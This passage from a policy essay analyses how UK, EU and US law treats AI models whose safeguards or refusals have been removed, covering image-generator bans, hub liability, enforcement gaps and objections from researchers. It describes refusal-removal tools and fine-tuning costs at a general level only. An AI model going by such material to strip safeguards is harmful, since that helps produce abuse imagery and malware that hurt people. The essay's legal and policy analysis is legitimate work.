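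The accused has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. A company that runs an image service can filter requests and close accounts, but someone who publishes weights can do almost nothing after the download, so a court would probably focus on what they did beforehand. Someone who deliberately removed an image model's safeguards would find this defence hard to use.

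Neither offence covers a text model that gives instructions for explosives or writes malware. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 might cover some of those models, because it criminalises supplying a program or data while believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. Prosecutors could in principle apply this to a stripped model that its maker advertises for offensive cyber operations. The maker could answer that security testers carry out such operations lawfully, and prosecutors would find that difficult to disprove without further evidence.

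### The EU's ban and its gaps

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on similar image tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied across the EU since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such images. The ban also covers a general image system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", but only if people can produce them "without requiring significant technical modification".

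Those words affect how the law divides responsibility between a developer and somebody who modifies its model. If a well-protected model produces these images only after substantial retraining, the person who retrained and released it is more likely to be held responsible. Responsibility is less clear when an automated tool can remove the safeguards in minutes. If regulators decide that using such a tool isn't a significant modification, developers of open image models would need safeguards that withstand it, and the tests of language models suggest that nobody yet knows how to build them. The regulation's introductory text does take open-source releases into account when it describes how a provider should correct misuse. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version may settle the question.

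The AI Act's definitions could exclude many uploads to a hub from the ban. The ban applies only to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Hugging Face Space that edits photographs would qualify, but a bare file of weights might not. Putting a system on the market also means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free, so a hobbyist could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The rules on use exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a person who makes such images at home would risk breaking criminal law rather than the AI Act.

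Companies that sell access have a harder time avoiding the law, but the fine for a small one may be low. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU is extending this rule to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. If it made a profit of €200,000 a year from the banned service, the fine wouldn't cancel that out, even if it were certain to be imposed. Regulators would also have to take the service off the market, or rely on national criminal law.

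The AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these rarely extend to people who modify the models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training on more than 5 trillion, assuming the same computing power per token. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 2.5 million tokens, which is 2 million times fewer, and editing the weights directly needs hardly any computing power. The threshold makes sense for deciding who should write technical documentation, but refusal removal will almost never reach it.

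The table compares the bans and offences as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Making or adapting a tool | Supplying it | Keeping or using it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse images | Yes | Yes | Possession | 5 years in prison | Not in force in late August |
| UK, fake intimate images | Yes | Yes | No | 3 years in prison | In force since 29 June |
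| EU, both kinds of image | No | Yes, if commercial | Use to make such images, unless personal | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December |

### What hubs are liable for

Both British offences exempt a company that stores a user's file if the company didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out. This gives hubs a reason to act on reports and makes a good detector useful to outsiders. If a researcher sends a hub the name of a model, its test results and a comparison with the original model, the hub will find it hard to claim ignorance.

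The same exemption may discourage hubs from scanning uploads themselves. A hub that scans every upload but ignores the results runs a greater risk of knowing about an illegal model and failing to remove it than one that never scans. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring large hubs to make reasonable checks, or by protecting those that scan in good faith and act on what they find.

Running a suspected abuse-image generator to check what it produces could create an illegal image. The EU regulation therefore allows legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence. Methods that examine the weights, or compare a file's hash with those of known tools, would be especially useful here because they don't produce any images. But most research on examining weights concerns text models, so a hub would first have to find out whether it works on image generators.

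Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has proposed tougher rules for online platforms on child abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue (IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026)). Such rules mainly concern images that people share, but a hub that also hosts image tools might decide to check the tools as well as the images.

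American law protects hubs more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most civil claims over what their users post, though not from federal criminal law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover the models used to make them.

In late April 2026, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of stripped models by a government-supported counterterrorism research centre, WXXI News reports. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easily people could get such software. The demonstration doesn't appear to have led to a bill that would outlaw stripping a language model or hosting a stripped one.

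### Enforcement so far

There is no publicly reported prosecution, fine or licence lawsuit over a language model with its safeguards removed. Published accounts of the new British and European rules on image tools also mention no penalties under them by early December 2026. The lack of reported penalties is weak evidence of how well the rules will work, because the British offence in force was only five months old by then and the EU's ban had just begun.

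In October, the Home Office published ten pages of guidance for British police on the intimate-image offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). But Refuge, a British charity that supports survivors of domestic abuse, describes conviction rates for the related crime of intimate image abuse as "woefully low" and wants better training for police and prosecutors. A low conviction rate reduces P in the deterrence condition, however long the maximum sentence.

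The EU started more visibly. The Brussels Times reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping the spread of "nudification" apps. These were requests for information, not penalties. The companies named help people find apps, and the newspaper lists no model hub among the recipients.

According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises reporting by Politico, a German think tank found that nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible that day. The sites are public and advertise what they do, so the authorities didn't need a sophisticated detector to find them.

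Part of the delay is administrative. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed their regulators 15 months after the deadline, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. These gaps matter more for modified models than for most AI products. According to Cuatrecasas, the EU's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company, or a company in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. When an unrelated developer builds a service on a modified Qwen model, a national regulator will usually have to deal with it.

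### Objections to penalties

Researchers worry that broad rules would punish useful work. WXXI News lists lawful uses for models that don't refuse requests, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The British offences have defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, but the sections that create the offences don't mention academic research. The crime-prevention defence might cover a university team building a detector for abuse-image generators, but few researchers would want to test that in court, so an explicit exemption for approved researchers would be safer.

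This objection is much stronger against a general ban on removing refusals than against the existing rules. Few people have a lawful reason to distribute a tool for making child abuse images, whereas a text model without refusals can be equally useful to a security tester and a fraudster. A law on text models would harm research less if it punished people who supply a model for use in a crime, rather than everyone who removes a model's refusals.

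The developer of a popular removal tool objects on political grounds. He told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what AI models may say, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structure forever". This concern is reasonable for political speech or sexual health, where companies often refuse too much. It is weaker for help with ransomware, and a law can treat these cases differently even if the same edit to the weights affects them all.

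Anonymous accounts are a more practical problem. Legal penalties require a name, but a hub can penalise an account without knowing who owns it. Suppose the uploader in the first table has a following worth $300 to them. If the hub closes the account whenever it finds a harmful model, the expected penalty becomes 0.9 × ($300 + 0.1 × $5,000), or $720, which is more than the $500 gain. This would work best on the few established accounts that publish a large share of the repackaged copies. Somebody with a new account has no following to lose and can open another.

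People can also move to a country with looser laws. The British offences partly address this by covering UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad, but they don't help against a foreigner who uploads a model from a country that won't cooperate. Governments are more likely to cooperate over child abuse images, which are illegal in most countries, than over a text model that answers questions about hacking.

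Even then, a foreign seller needs local customers to find the service and pay for it. Bruna Martins dos Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, argues that oversight should include app stores, platforms and payment services, according to UA.News. Civitai's mass deletion showed that pressure from payment companies can get models removed without anyone having to identify their makers. But payment companies may cut off lawful businesses to avoid trouble, so a regulator that relies on them should give those businesses a quick way to appeal.
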